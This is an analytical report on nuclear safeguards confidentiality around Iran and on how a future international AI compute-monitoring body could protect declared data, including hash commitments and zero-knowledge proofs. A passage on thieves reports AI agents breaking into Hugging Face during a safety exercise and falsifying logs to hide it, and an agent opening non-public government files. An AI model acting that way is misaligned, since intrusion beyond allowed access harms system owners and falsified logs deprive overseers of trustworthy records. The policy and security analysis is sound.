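The normal protections do not help much with this fear. Paragraph 8 suits drawings, which are hard to memorise in detail, but a location is short enough that an inspector who reads it in Tehran will still know it in Vienna. Managed access can hide a centrifuge behind a panel, but an inspector who visits a plant learns where it is and can usually see whether the bombs reached it. The Agency's February offer to examine the Isfahan design in Tehran would have kept the papers in Iran but would probably still have revealed the site's location.

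Even a written report that most of the uranium had survived would be useful to Washington, and if the report said none had survived, inspectors might later disprove it.

The official's legal argument was weaker. He said the safeguards agreement did not anticipate war, and that Article 68, which requires a prompt report when nuclear material may have been lost, was meant for floods, fires and similar accidents. He also recounted that an Australian delegate asked in 1970 whether such a clause covered war. The Agency's representative answered that it officially did not, but that in practice there was no alternative to reading it as if it did. That exchange supports the Agency at least as much as it supports Iran. The official's suggestion to amend the agreement was better. Either side may propose an amendment, but both must accept it.

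There is also evidence for concealment. Iran went back to giving the Agency late notice of new plants four years before its declared facilities were bombed in open war, although sabotage and assassinations had already begun. In the 2000s it forged a company's history to mislead the Agency. On the first day of the war it moved to "special measures" for its nuclear material, and it has not said what they were. The traffic near the Isfahan tunnels in early 2026 might have been there to move uranium, but it might also have been there to clear debris or reinforce the entrance.

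According to The Insider, a Russian news site, on 12 November 2026 the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's Supreme Leader, urged the leadership to consider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to review its defence doctrine. This shows that some people in Tehran now openly want a bomb, but not that anyone has acted on that wish.

Much of what Iran has done fits both readings. Iran would keep inspectors out of the bombed enrichment plants if it feared another attack or if it had moved uranium out of them. Hiding uranium from bombers also hides it from inspectors. Letting inspectors into Bushehr fits both readings too, because the plant's location is public and it runs on Russian fuel, so Iran had little to hide there. But physical danger is not the whole explanation for keeping inspectors out of other sites, because Iran reported attacks on the Bushehr site in March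 and April 2026 and still admitted inspectors in early June.

Iran let inspectors into the Tehran Research Reactor and a nearby laboratory in autumn 2025 but not in summer 2026, despite repeated notices. Fear of targeting explains very little of this change, because the sites' locations are well known, inspectors had recently been inside, and the Agency judged that the June 2025 attacks had not affected either site. Retaliation explains it better, since Iran had announced that it would respond in kind to the American withdrawal from the memorandum.

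Gharib Abadi's conditions also suggest that data protection is not Iran's main concern. A state worried mainly about its data would ask for better protection, such as fewer readers or less detail in the reports, but Iran has asked for an end to the war and for concessions from Washington. Its fear of another attack is probably genuine, but it is also using access as leverage. The two motives strengthen each other because the uranium gives Iran more bargaining power while nobody knows where it is.

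The memorandum is the best evidence against the worst suspicion, that Iran has diverted uranium to a weapon. By signing it, Iran accepted that inspectors might supervise the dilution of its uranium on site, which would have revealed where the uranium was and made it much less useful for a weapon. But signing committed Iran to little until there was a final deal, and the memorandum collapsed before anyone could test it. No public evidence shows that Iran has diverted uranium to a weapon, but the Agency has found that it cannot rule this out.

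A compromise would have to let inspectors confirm the amount of uranium without telling the Board where it is. Iran could, for example, bring the containers in batches to a known site, where inspectors would weigh and seal them. But Iran might not dare to move them where American satellites could detect them, and the Agency would be checking only what Iran chose to bring. The official in the December interview said Iran had "various other methods" of proving that it had not diverted anything, but he did not describe any.

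## What would an AI monitoring body be told, and who would want to steal it?

As of December 2026, no international body collects states' declarations about AI, and no governments appear to be negotiating to create one. But some leaders want an equivalent of the IAEA, and researchers have published fairly detailed plans for what it would check. Under those plans, states would declare their data centres, AI chips and how those chips had been used. Some of this information is already nearly public. A thief could use the most sensitive part, the AI models and the code behind them, almost as soon as he had copied it.

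### Where the diplomacy stands

The closest governments have come to proposing such a body is a statement signed by 22 political leaders on 21 September 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems reach certain levels of capability. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, also prefers an IAEA-like agency inside the UN but wants to keep other options open, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026)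 notes that the United States, China, Britain and France are not among the signatories.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, a scientific panel and a forum called the Global Dialogue (Stokel-Walker 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). Neither carries out inspections. On 23 November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to begin discussing a framework that would include independent oversight of advanced models (quoted in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He wants it within a year. But his appeal is not binding, and there is no sign of a commitment from Washington or Beijing, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*.

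Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the two sides expected to compare ways of testing models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that when the two sides announced the channel, they had not defined which incidents would justify using it or what each would disclose. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report incidents, and that how long the channel lasted would depend on how they protected sensitive information.

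Anything more ambitious looks unlikely. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, and the Chinese account of his meeting with Xi describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Neither side has explained how it would check that the other was keeping this promise.

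### Why the plans count chips

The most detailed plans come from researchers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the American research organisation RAND, studies how states could check each other's large-scale AI work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys similar methods for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the institute's draft treaty.

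All three focus on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. An inspector cannot easily see that a company has found a better algorithm. But training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Scher and Thiergart would track the chips rather than search for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites.

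The draft treaty would bar states from allowing training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The treaty would also ban groups of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

If each H100 manages 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, a hidden cluster of sixteen would pass 10²² operations, the threshold for approval, in about a week. It would need 10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) seconds, or about two years, to reach the banned size.

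These limits are much stricter than anything a government has proposed, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist. Counting compute also becomes a weaker check over time, because better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same number of operations each year, so the draft restricts some research as well. A looser agreement could use the same method with higher limits, and states would still have to declare much the same kinds of information.

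### What a state would have to declare

Baker and colleagues divide the work into two tasks. The first is checking that declared uses of compute follow the rules, which requires a state to show what it ran. The second is checking that there are no undeclared uses, which requires the state to account for all its large groups of chips.

| Information | What a thief could do with it | What outsiders already know |
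|---|---|---|
| Data-centre sites and power supply | Choose targets for strikes or sabotage | The location and rough size of many large sites |
| Chip numbers, types and owners | Measure a rival's capacity; find chips that export controls were meant to stop | Rough totals from sales, less about who holds them |
| Chip shipments and transfers | Learn which routes the monitors watch and smuggle chips by others | Very little |
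| Size and dates of training runs | Judge a rival's progress and predict its next model | Estimates, usually after release |
| Logs of chip activity | Work out training methods; identify customers | Almost nothing |
| Code, training data and models | Copy them, or search them for weaknesses | What developers choose to publish |
| Model fingerprints, short codes computed from a model's files | Confirm that a stolen copy is genuine; see that two users have the same model | Anyone can compute them for models whose files are public |
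| Names of staff, interviewees and informants | Recruit, threaten or punish them | The names of people who publish |

Most of the material would probably be logs. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips have done, verifiers confirm that the registry is accurate, and the operator shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation.

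Under the draft treaty's limit, the registry would have to be almost complete. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. On the same assumption about speed, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 278,000 chip-hours, less than 4% of the total. The operator would therefore have to explain more than 96% of the site's work, including work for paying customers. A bank or defence ministry that rents chips there may not want a foreign inspector to know what it used them for.

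Verifiers would also need to check whether the registry is accurate. They could re-run part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust, which requires the code and data for that part. They could also attach devices that intercept the data passing between chips. Someone who broke into either system might get much the same material as by breaking into the developer's own systems. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could compromise sensitive information, and want confidentiality built into the technology from the start.

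The body would hold less personal data than other data, but a leak of it could do the most direct harm. All three plans rely partly on interviews with staff and on whistleblowers. If a government learned which of its engineers had told the body about a secret project, those engineers would be in serious danger.

### What is hardly worth protecting

A data centre that draws as much electricity as a town is difficult to hide. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the power capacity of the largest AI data centres from planning documents, company statements and satellite images, where visible cooling equipment is a useful clue. The number of chips can then be roughly estimated from the power capacity. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a 140-megawatt site can hold around 100,000 chips. This estimate could easily be wrong by a third or more,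 because newer chips use more power and operators fill buildings gradually.

A state would therefore lose little if someone stole a list of its biggest commercial sites. Similarly, the locations of Natanz and Fordow were public long before anyone bombed them. The exact layout of a site's electricity supply is more sensitive, because an attacker could use it to shut the site down by hitting a substation instead of the building.

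Smaller and military sites need more protection. Sixteen H100s fit into two servers, which an ordinary office building could house and no satellite would find. A complete register under the draft treaty would include places that foreign intelligence services had never noticed. The draft's enforcement measures include sanctions and disrupting the development of superintelligence, so a government that feared being accused of cheating might reasonably see the register as a list of places its accusers could attack.

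### Smuggling routes and rivals' progress

A chip's location can matter a great deal even when the building is well known. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company is headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

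An accurate register would show the US government which Chinese companies were using which chips in those countries. China would therefore have a reason to leave those chips out of its declarations or to refuse to declare anything, and the host countries might lose business if they declared them. A smuggler would want information about the inspections, such as which warehouses inspectors had visited, how often they came back and which serial numbers they had recorded.

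Training records would help a competitor plan. Suppose a company declares, under a looser agreement than the draft treaty, that it has started a run of 10²⁷ operations on 100,000 chips with the speed assumed above. The run will take 10²⁷ ÷ (10⁵ × 10¹⁵) seconds, or about 116 days. A rival who saw the declaration could estimate when the company would have a new model to test, and bring forward its own release or try to hire the people involved. An investor could trade on the information. A defence ministry would learn how far behind it was, which might reassure it or lead it to start a crash programme.

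Old declarations are much less useful for this purpose, because outsiders can often estimate a model's training compute after its release. Scher and colleagues give public estimates of about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Delaying declarations would remove some of the danger, but a body that received them months late would struggle to stop a forbidden training run.

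### How this differs from nuclear secrets

Information about locations raises the same problem for AI as for nuclear plants. The other categories of information differ, mostly in ways that make the AI body's job harder.

Uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find later, as they did at Turquzabad and Varamin, but a training run leaves no such residue on the chips. The evidence that remains is in the records, the power readings and the finished model. An AI monitoring body would therefore depend much more than the IAEA does on the operator's own files, which are also what a competitor would most like to have.

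A stolen AI model is also quicker to use than stolen centrifuge drawings. Someone with the drawings still has to find special materials, build the machines and make them work, which can take years, whereas running a finished model requires far fewer chips than training it did. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, once they leave the developer's control. AI secrets probably lose their value faster, though. Few spies want a three-year-old model, but a good centrifuge design can help a bomb programme for decades.

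A chip is easier than uranium to put to use in a new place, because it needs only a server, electricity and cooling, and it has plenty of lawful buyers. A declaration of where the chips are will therefore go out of date quickly, and frequent updates would give an eavesdropper more messages to intercept. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that could report their position by answering signals from servers around the world, with the response time showing roughly how far away they are. This might reveal only a general location. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so a theft could make the register of chip locations inaccurate as well as expose it.

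The draft treaty would also give the states most likely to spy seats on the governing body. Its Executive Council would begin with the United States and China, and the treaty explicitly allows each to gather its own information on the other. These two main competitors would direct the inspectorate that holds both sides' secrets, whereas 35 governments, some of which distrust each other, share control of the IAEA's Board.

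### Who already holds developers' secrets

Some public authorities already receive confidential information from AI companies. None of them holds anything like a full register of compute.

**The EU AI Office**, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Developers must document the compute and energy used in training, among other things, and give the document to the Office on request. They must also notify the Commission when a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations. Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code.

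California's Office of Emergency Services has received reports of critical safety incidents from large developers since January 2026. State law exempts these reports from public-records requests.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests some models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers, so it may learn of capabilities and weaknesses unknown to the public.

**The US Commerce Department** handles export licences for advanced chips, and these licences identify buyers and destinations. Of the four, it comes closest to holding chip inventories. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the email of Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary. No published account shows that they took licensing files.

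No theft of AI developers' files from these offices seems to have been publicly reported. That is only mildly reassuring, because the European and Californian duties are recent and an office that lost such files might not announce it. The offices' secrecy rules are also easier to enforce than the IAEA's, because a European or American official who leaks can be taken to court at home, while an international official would normally have immunity.

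### The likely thieves

**States** have the strongest motive to steal the files and the most experience. The United States listened to Iraqi communications through UNSCOM's equipment, Russian intelligence officers prepared to break into the chemical weapons inspectorate's wifi, and Iran collected confidential IAEA documents. An AI monitoring body would attract these countries' intelligence services and others, because its files would have commercial as well as military value. The United States and China would gain the most from reading each other's declarations, and might also want to read those of smaller states that host their companies' chips.

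Insider risk would be hard to avoid. The body would need people who understand chips and training code well enough to notice a false declaration, and most of them would have worked for the companies under inspection or hope to work for them later. UNSCOM had a similar problem with experts on loan from defence ministries. The AI industry has already had at least one serious case of insider theft. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets for copying confidential files on the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology firms.

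**AI agents**, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are a new source of breaches. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it, according to a Reuters report carried by VOA. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a government portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A government review found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update. Anthropic, another AI developer, reported that its systems had reached outside computers during tests after a configuration error gave them internet access.

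All three developments emerged in tests, before the systems reached customers, so a monitoring body could lose data to an agent that nobody had told to attack it. A state that did send an agent to attack could also claim that the agent had escaped. Investigators never established who was behind the 2012 theft from the IAEA, and such a claim would make the next theft even harder to attribute.

Falsified logs are a particular concern because plans for monitoring compute depend heavily on logs. If an agent can alter the record of its own activity, a developer might unknowingly send the body a false declaration. The body would then need a second source, such as the sensors Baker and colleagues propose, and those sensors would produce more data to steal.

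The incidents are limited evidence about networks deliberately disconnected from the internet, because a statistics portal and a commercial platform have to be reachable from it. Agents that can search thousands of machines with little effort are more likely to find something like the IAEA's old server in 2012.

Developers restrict access to their most capable hacking tools. Under Trusted Access for Cyber and Project Glasswing, OpenAI and Anthropic check users' identities and can withdraw access. These checks are imperfect. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone for 18 days. A thief who stole a model's weights would not have to pass these checks and could use the model to attack other targets.

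## Could such a body keep declared compute data confidential?

An AI monitoring body could probably keep most declared compute data secret, mainly by holding very little of it. It could store everything centrally and rely on secrecy rules, much as the IAEA does. It could instead leave the data with each state and send people to read it there. Or states could use cryptography to prove facts about their records without letting anyone else read them.

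Each of these designs has to cope with the problems that made the nuclear and chemical inspectorates lose information or nearly lose it: neglected computers, visitors with compromised devices, insiders, lawful recipients who leaked, and foreign intelligence services that intercepted messages.

### A central store

The fullest plan for a central store is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. An office called the Coalition Technical Body would run the system, and each state would owe it a steady supply of data:

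- Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, the state would register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, giving the location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers and how they are connected.
- It would update the register at least every 90 days.
- It would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and the office would have to approve the move.
- It would report each training run of more than 10²² operations in advance and let the office examine all the code and training data.

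Article X obliges the office to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets, in terms close to the IAEA's promise. In their notes on the article, Scher and colleagues write that IAEA staff "face criminal penalties for leaks." That is an overstatement, since the Agency cannot prosecute anyone itself. The draft's articles contain no criminal penalty for staff of the new office who leak.

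Negotiators could add criminal penalties for leaks, but member states would have to write them into law, agree on who could prosecute, and waive staff immunity in advance. Germany wanted IAEA members to do something similar in the 1990s but did not get it. The penalties would worry a technician tempted to sell a file, but they would matter less to an employee spying for his own government, which would be unlikely to prosecute him.

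A more serious problem is that the draft requires the office to share declarations with the United States and China. Under Article X, the office gives both governments "all information it receives or generates" for their own verification teams and "does not filter or withhold information" from them. The article lists declarations, registers, monitoring data and inspection results. Malaysia's register, for example, would go to Washington and Beijing with every serial number in it.

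This clause also conflicts with other parts of the draft. Article IV lets the office demand copies of a model during training and when it is finished, and Article XIII bars governments from access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. But Article X tells the office to withhold nothing from Washington and Beijing, with no exception for models. Two paragraphs before that instruction, Article X also tells the office to protect the identity of whistleblowers, so a Chinese engineer who had reported a secret project would have to rely on the office following the earlier paragraph. A lawyer could argue that the specific protections override the general duty to share, but the text should settle the point.

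Scher and colleagues propose the sharing clause because they believe that neither the United States nor China would rely on an international office's analysis without doing its own. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted something comparable in 1991, when a classified agreement accompanying the START I treaty committed them to exchange the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons. But that exchange was mutual, whereas under the AI draft Malaysia would hand over its register without being entitled to see anyone else's.

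Even without the clause, an intruder who found one neglected computer at the office might reach every state's register. The clause would add full copies in the US and Chinese bureaucracies, where the office could not control who read them. Those two governments would not need to intercept the data, and other countries' spies could look for it in three places instead of one.

### Leaving the data with the state

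The IAEA already lets states keep sensitive drawings on their own territory and show them to inspectors there. The draft treaty applies the same idea to training code and data. The office's staff could review them at the training facility, under supervision and with a log of who opened what, and inspectors could not take away data or storage devices.

An inspector who leaves the files behind needs a way to tell whether the operator has altered them by the next visit. A hash function provides one by turning a file of any length into a short code that changes completely if even one character of the file changes. The inspector runs the function on the first visit and takes away only the code. If running it again on the next visit gives the same code, the file has not changed.

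For the logs of chip activity, which also cover customers' work, Baker and colleagues list several ways to limit the exposure. Customers could keep their own logs and produce them on request, small customers could be exempt, and operators could encrypt what they hold and delete it after a few days if nothing looked wrong. An operator could also keep only a sample:

1. The operator sends the inspector a code for each record.
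2. The inspector picks some of the codes at random.
3. The operator stores the matching records for a later check and deletes the others.

The operator cannot swap a record after the inspector chooses it, because a different record would have a different code. But if the inspector chose while the work was still running, the operator could cheat by changing what the chips did next. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data would cost about 0.01% or less of the cost of processing it with a large model.

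They also describe how a company's employees could check a declaration without showing it to the inspector. The company would put its declared code and its account of how it divided its chips between projects on a single computer. An employee would read the parts about his own work while representatives of both sides sat where they could not see the screen. The inspector could take a hash of the files to confirm that the company had made the same declaration elsewhere. The company would know that the inspector had not read its code, and the employee could report a false entry more safely because his employer would not know which entries he had looked at.

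Keeping the data in the country greatly reduces what a hacker or a careless diplomat can expose, because only hash codes, inspectors' notes and reports of findings would be held elsewhere. A neglected computer could still leak the data, but it would belong to the operator, who has to guard these files anyway. The host would worry that an inspector's laptop carried malware, and the inspector would worry that the host had tampered with the laptop overnight. They could avoid this by using machines that never leave the site. An inspector who has read the training code could still describe it to someone else.

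This arrangement has two larger drawbacks. It needs many people, because the draft treaty calls for continuous on-site checks of chip use. If that meant keeping two inspectors at each of 200 sites around the clock, and each post took five people to cover shifts and leave, the body would need about 2,000 inspectors for a single state. The IAEA had 276 for the whole world in 2018. Cameras and sensors could replace many of the inspectors but would produce more data to protect.

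The state can also withhold data from the Agency. Iran kept the recordings from the Agency's cameras in 2021 and never handed them over. A developer could withhold its logs just as easily, and if it deleted them after a few days, it would have nothing to hand over even if the dispute were later resolved.

### Committing to a declaration without showing it

A state can use hash codes to fix the content of a declaration before anyone reads it. The US National Academies of Sciences suggested in 2005 that cryptography could help nuclear powers exchange sensitive declarations. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) develops this idea into a detailed design for a list of nuclear sites.

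They had North Korea in mind. The United States wanted a complete declaration of its nuclear programme at the start of talks, and North Korea had reason to fear that the declaration would serve as a target list if the talks failed. A government asked to register all its AI data centres would face much the same risk. Under the design, it would commit to the whole list at once and reveal the sites one at a time.

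For a register of 200 data centres, it could work like this:

1. The state writes an entry for each site, adds a secret random number to it, and turns each entry into a hash code.
2. It joins the codes in pairs and turns each pair into a new code. It repeats this until a single code is left, which takes eight rounds for 200 sites.
3. It gives that last code to the monitoring body. The code is short enough to write on a slip of paper.
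4. When the body asks about a site, the state hands over the entry, its random number and the eight codes needed to repeat the calculation up to the top.
5. The body repeats the calculation. If it arrives at the code it received at the start, the entry was in the original list and nobody has changed it since.

The body learns nothing about the other 199 sites. Cryptographers call the structure a Merkle tree.

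Philippe and colleagues added two refinements that would suit data centres. Each entry can have layers, so a state can first reveal that a site exists and give the number of chips only before an inspection. Each entry also includes a random number supplied by the other side, which proves that the state wrote the entry after receiving that number.

#### Why each entry needs its own random number

A thief cannot reverse a hash function, but he can guess an entry, calculate its hash and see whether it matches. This is easy if no random number is added to the entry before hashing, because real entries are fairly predictable.

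Philippe and colleagues divide the map of North Korea into 151,200 squares, each roughly a mile wide. If an entry contained only a square, one of 20 types of site and a number of chips between 1 and 1,000, there would be 151,200 × 20 × 1,000 possible entries, or about 3 billion. A single graphics chip can make a billion guesses a second, so the thief could try them all in three seconds.

If the state adds a random 256-bit number, the thief also has to guess that number, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Each entry needs a different number, because if the whole list shared one, opening the first entry would reveal it and the thief could then guess the other entries.

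Empty squares need random numbers too. In the North Korean design, every square on the map has an entry, and most entries record that there is no site. Without random numbers, all the empty squares would have the same code, and the thief could find the real sites by looking for codes that differed.

#### How many sites the state has to reveal

Suppose 10 of the 200 entries are false, perhaps because the state has understated the number of chips. The body picks some entries at random, the state opens them, and inspectors visit to compare them with the buildings. The chance that k openings include at least one false entry is

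P = 1 − (190/200) × (189/199) × … with k fractions in all.

For 10 openings, the fractions run from 190/200 to 181/191 and multiply to about 0.59, so the chance is about 41%.

| Sites opened | Chance of finding a false entry if 10 are false | If only one is false |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41% | 5% |
| 30 | 81% | 15% |
| 51 | 95% | 26% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 50% |

A verifier who wants an 81% chance of detecting cheating therefore has to learn the details of 30 sites, and one who wants 95% needs the details of more than a quarter of the list. But even a 41% risk of being caught may deter a government from cheating. Repeating the exercise each year would also raise the chance of detection, although each round would expose more sites.

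The body must choose the entries itself, after the state has committed. Philippe and colleagues accept that North Korea might prefer to choose the order and start with sites everyone already knows. That could still be useful early in a negotiation, but the percentages in the table would no longer apply, because a state that chose which sites to open would leave the false ones until last.

### Proving that a rule holds

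A state can sometimes use a zero-knowledge proof to show the body that its records follow an agreed rule without revealing them. The state runs a program on the records to produce a short file, which the body checks with its own program. If the records break the rule, the state cannot, in practice, produce a file that passes.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) applies this to individual weapons. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of records with eleven fields, including time, location, status, the operation performed and the people responsible. Whenever somebody moves or repairs the warhead, its owner sends the other country a commitment to the new record and a proof that the change obeys the treaty. The treaty might, for example, allow technicians to dismantle warheads only at certain sites. The other country does not learn which site or warhead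 is involved, or how many warheads there are. At agreed intervals, it may ask the owner to open chosen fields of past records.

An AI register could use similar proofs. A state could show that its committed entries add up to no more than an agreed number of chips, that no serial number appears twice, or that every chip that left one site arrived at another.

Proofs of this kind leak a little information. In one of Perry's examples, the United States services a warhead at its Pantex plant in Texas, and Russia later asks the United States to open the location, the operation and the link to the previous record. Russia can then use the treaty's rules to work out the location and status in the previous record, which remains unopened. A rival could also match the timing of new commitments with truck movements in satellite pictures. With an AI register, an observer would learn quite a lot from a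 commitment sent on the day a convoy leaves a warehouse.

The proofs also fail when something unusual happens. Perry imagines a blizzard that delays a Russian train for 24 hours, so the journey takes longer than the treaty allows and Russia can no longer prove that it kept the rules. Russia has to mark the record as an exception and reveal the reason, and the United States either accepts this or takes it to a joint commission. Each accident at a data centre would likewise force the operator to either disclose something or look guilty.

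The programs also depend on secrets. Perry calculates all of a country's random numbers from one long-term key, which saves storing millions of them. But anyone who stole the key could regenerate the numbers and go back to guessing entries. Perry's type of proof also needs a one-time setup, and anyone who kept the secret values from it could forge proofs. Rivals would have to carry out the setup together in a way that prevented either from learning those values.

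The United States and Russia do not trust each other's hash functions, so Perry runs an American one and a Russian one side by side and joins the two codes. A cheat would have to defeat both functions to change an entry. Using both does not make the entry more secret, because someone who could reverse either function could read it. China and the United States would need to take more care over secrecy if they adopted the method.

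Cryptography also cannot make a false record true. Perry argues that nuclear powers keep accurate databases out of self-interest, because an army that falsifies its records may lose track of a bomb. Companies have commercial reasons to know where their chips are, but they would risk far less by keeping a second, false set of books than an army would with its warheads.

Zero-knowledge proofs are much better suited to a register than to a training run. Proving a calculation typically takes thousands of times as much computing as doing it. A proof covering a run of 10²² operations, the smallest that the draft treaty would monitor, would therefore need at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times as many as the largest run the draft would permit.

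### Checking data inside sealed hardware

To check what a training run did, researchers rely on hardware that both sides trust. Some AI chips already have a feature called Confidential Computing, which encrypts data while the chip is working on it and hides it even from the owner of the machine. A monitoring body could use it as follows:

1. Both sides read the source code of a checking program and approve it.
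2. The chip starts the program and issues a signed statement identifying the software it is running, so that the body knows nobody has replaced it.
3. The operator sends in its logs in encrypted form, and the chip decrypts them only inside its protected area.
4. The program adds up the chip-hours and releases one agreed answer, for example that fewer than 278,000 are unexplained, too few for a banned run.

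An insider at the monitoring body or a hacker who broke into its computers would see only that answer. Someone who intercepted the logs would get them in encrypted form.

This works only if the chips are secure, and according to Scher and Thiergart, existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. The chip's owner may want to cheat, and has the chip in his own building with as much time and equipment as he likes. Chinese officials would also have to believe that the American company that designs most of these chips had left no back door. Baker and colleagues include untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges, and warn that insecure chips might need replacing.

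Two proposals are meant to avoid relying on the chips. One is a separate security processor attached to each chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could compare the contents of the chip's memory with what the operator has declared. The other is a small "trusted cluster" that both countries guard and use to re-run parts of declared jobs. Two honest runs of the same job can disagree, because AI chips often add numbers in a different order each time and round them slightly differently, and cheating could go undetected within that difference. Baker and colleagues identify six such obstacles for running a finished model and think that fairly simple methods, such as doing the arithmetic in whole numbers, can remove all of them.

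These devices would bring back a problem from Iraq, where American technicians hid antennas in the relay stations that served UN inspectors' cameras. Whoever builds a device that sits next to a rival's most valuable computers has a good opportunity to spy. Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet the devices extensively and restrict what they can do. This is reasonable but slow, and neither side could be quite sure that the installed device was identical to the one it had examined.

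### How the designs compare

| Route of loss | Central store | Data kept by the state | Commitments, proofs and sealed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected computers | One break-in could expose many states | A break-in exposes one operator | Stolen codes are useless without the random numbers or keys |
| Compromised visitors | Malware could copy files from delegates' or inspectors' devices | Shared machines that stay on site remove most of the risk | Visitors carry little, but someone could bug the checking devices |
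| Insiders | Staff could copy whole registers; penalties deter some | Inspectors remember what they read | Staff see only opened entries and answers; the device's builders become the main risk |
| Lawful recipients who leak | Severe if the United States and China receive everything | Limited to findings | Limited to opened entries and answers |
| State interception | Regular updates give spies a steady supply of messages | Little travels except reports | Intercepted codes reveal little beyond their timing |

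A monitoring body could combine these methods. States could commit to the chip register using hash codes and open randomly chosen entries, inspectors could examine code and data on site, and the body could store only the hash codes, the opened entries and its conclusions. This would probably protect confidentiality far better than the draft treaty does. It would also give the United States and China much less raw data to analyze themselves, so they might refuse to join.

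### What exists, and how long the rest would take

Hash functions already protect ordinary internet traffic, and a competent programmer could build a sealed register in weeks. But Philippe and colleagues worked through their design with a made-up storage site, and no state appears to have used it for a real declaration. North Korea would have had only about 100 to 200 sites to declare. A large country's register under the draft treaty could be much longer, which would make inspections harder, though the extra entries would be easy to hash.

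The warhead passport has gone further. Perry and Zhukov published working code, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, where the project began, demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. Perry and Zhukov also built the treaty rules with recently retired American officials who had been responsible for the US and Russian warhead databases. The passport remains a prototype, and no treaty uses it. Perry cites Zcash, a digital currency that uses similar proofs, as evidence that the method works at scale. Zcash shows that the mathematics works, but it has not been tested by states trying to hide warheads from inspectors.

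Baker and colleagues make the best general case for optimism. After a literature review and 18 expert interviews, they proposed six ways to verify an AI agreement, three based on hardware and three on people, and found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified. The methods are largely independent, so if one failed, the others could still catch a violation. But Baker and colleagues say many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been rigorously tested, and that a determined state could probably get around the hardware methods until there is substantial progress.

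Scher and Thiergart are more sceptical about the technology. In 2024 they judged that most verification methods still needed years of research, and called data centres that rivals could both trust "a tall order." But they thought engineers could design and test one version of the security processor in less than two years. A year later, Scher and colleagues cited an estimate of two to five years for location checks and similar controls built into chips, with weaker versions possible in months. They knew of no significant progress since that estimate. Their draft therefore relies on on-site inspectors, and requires operators to switch chips off if nobody can verify what the chips are doing.

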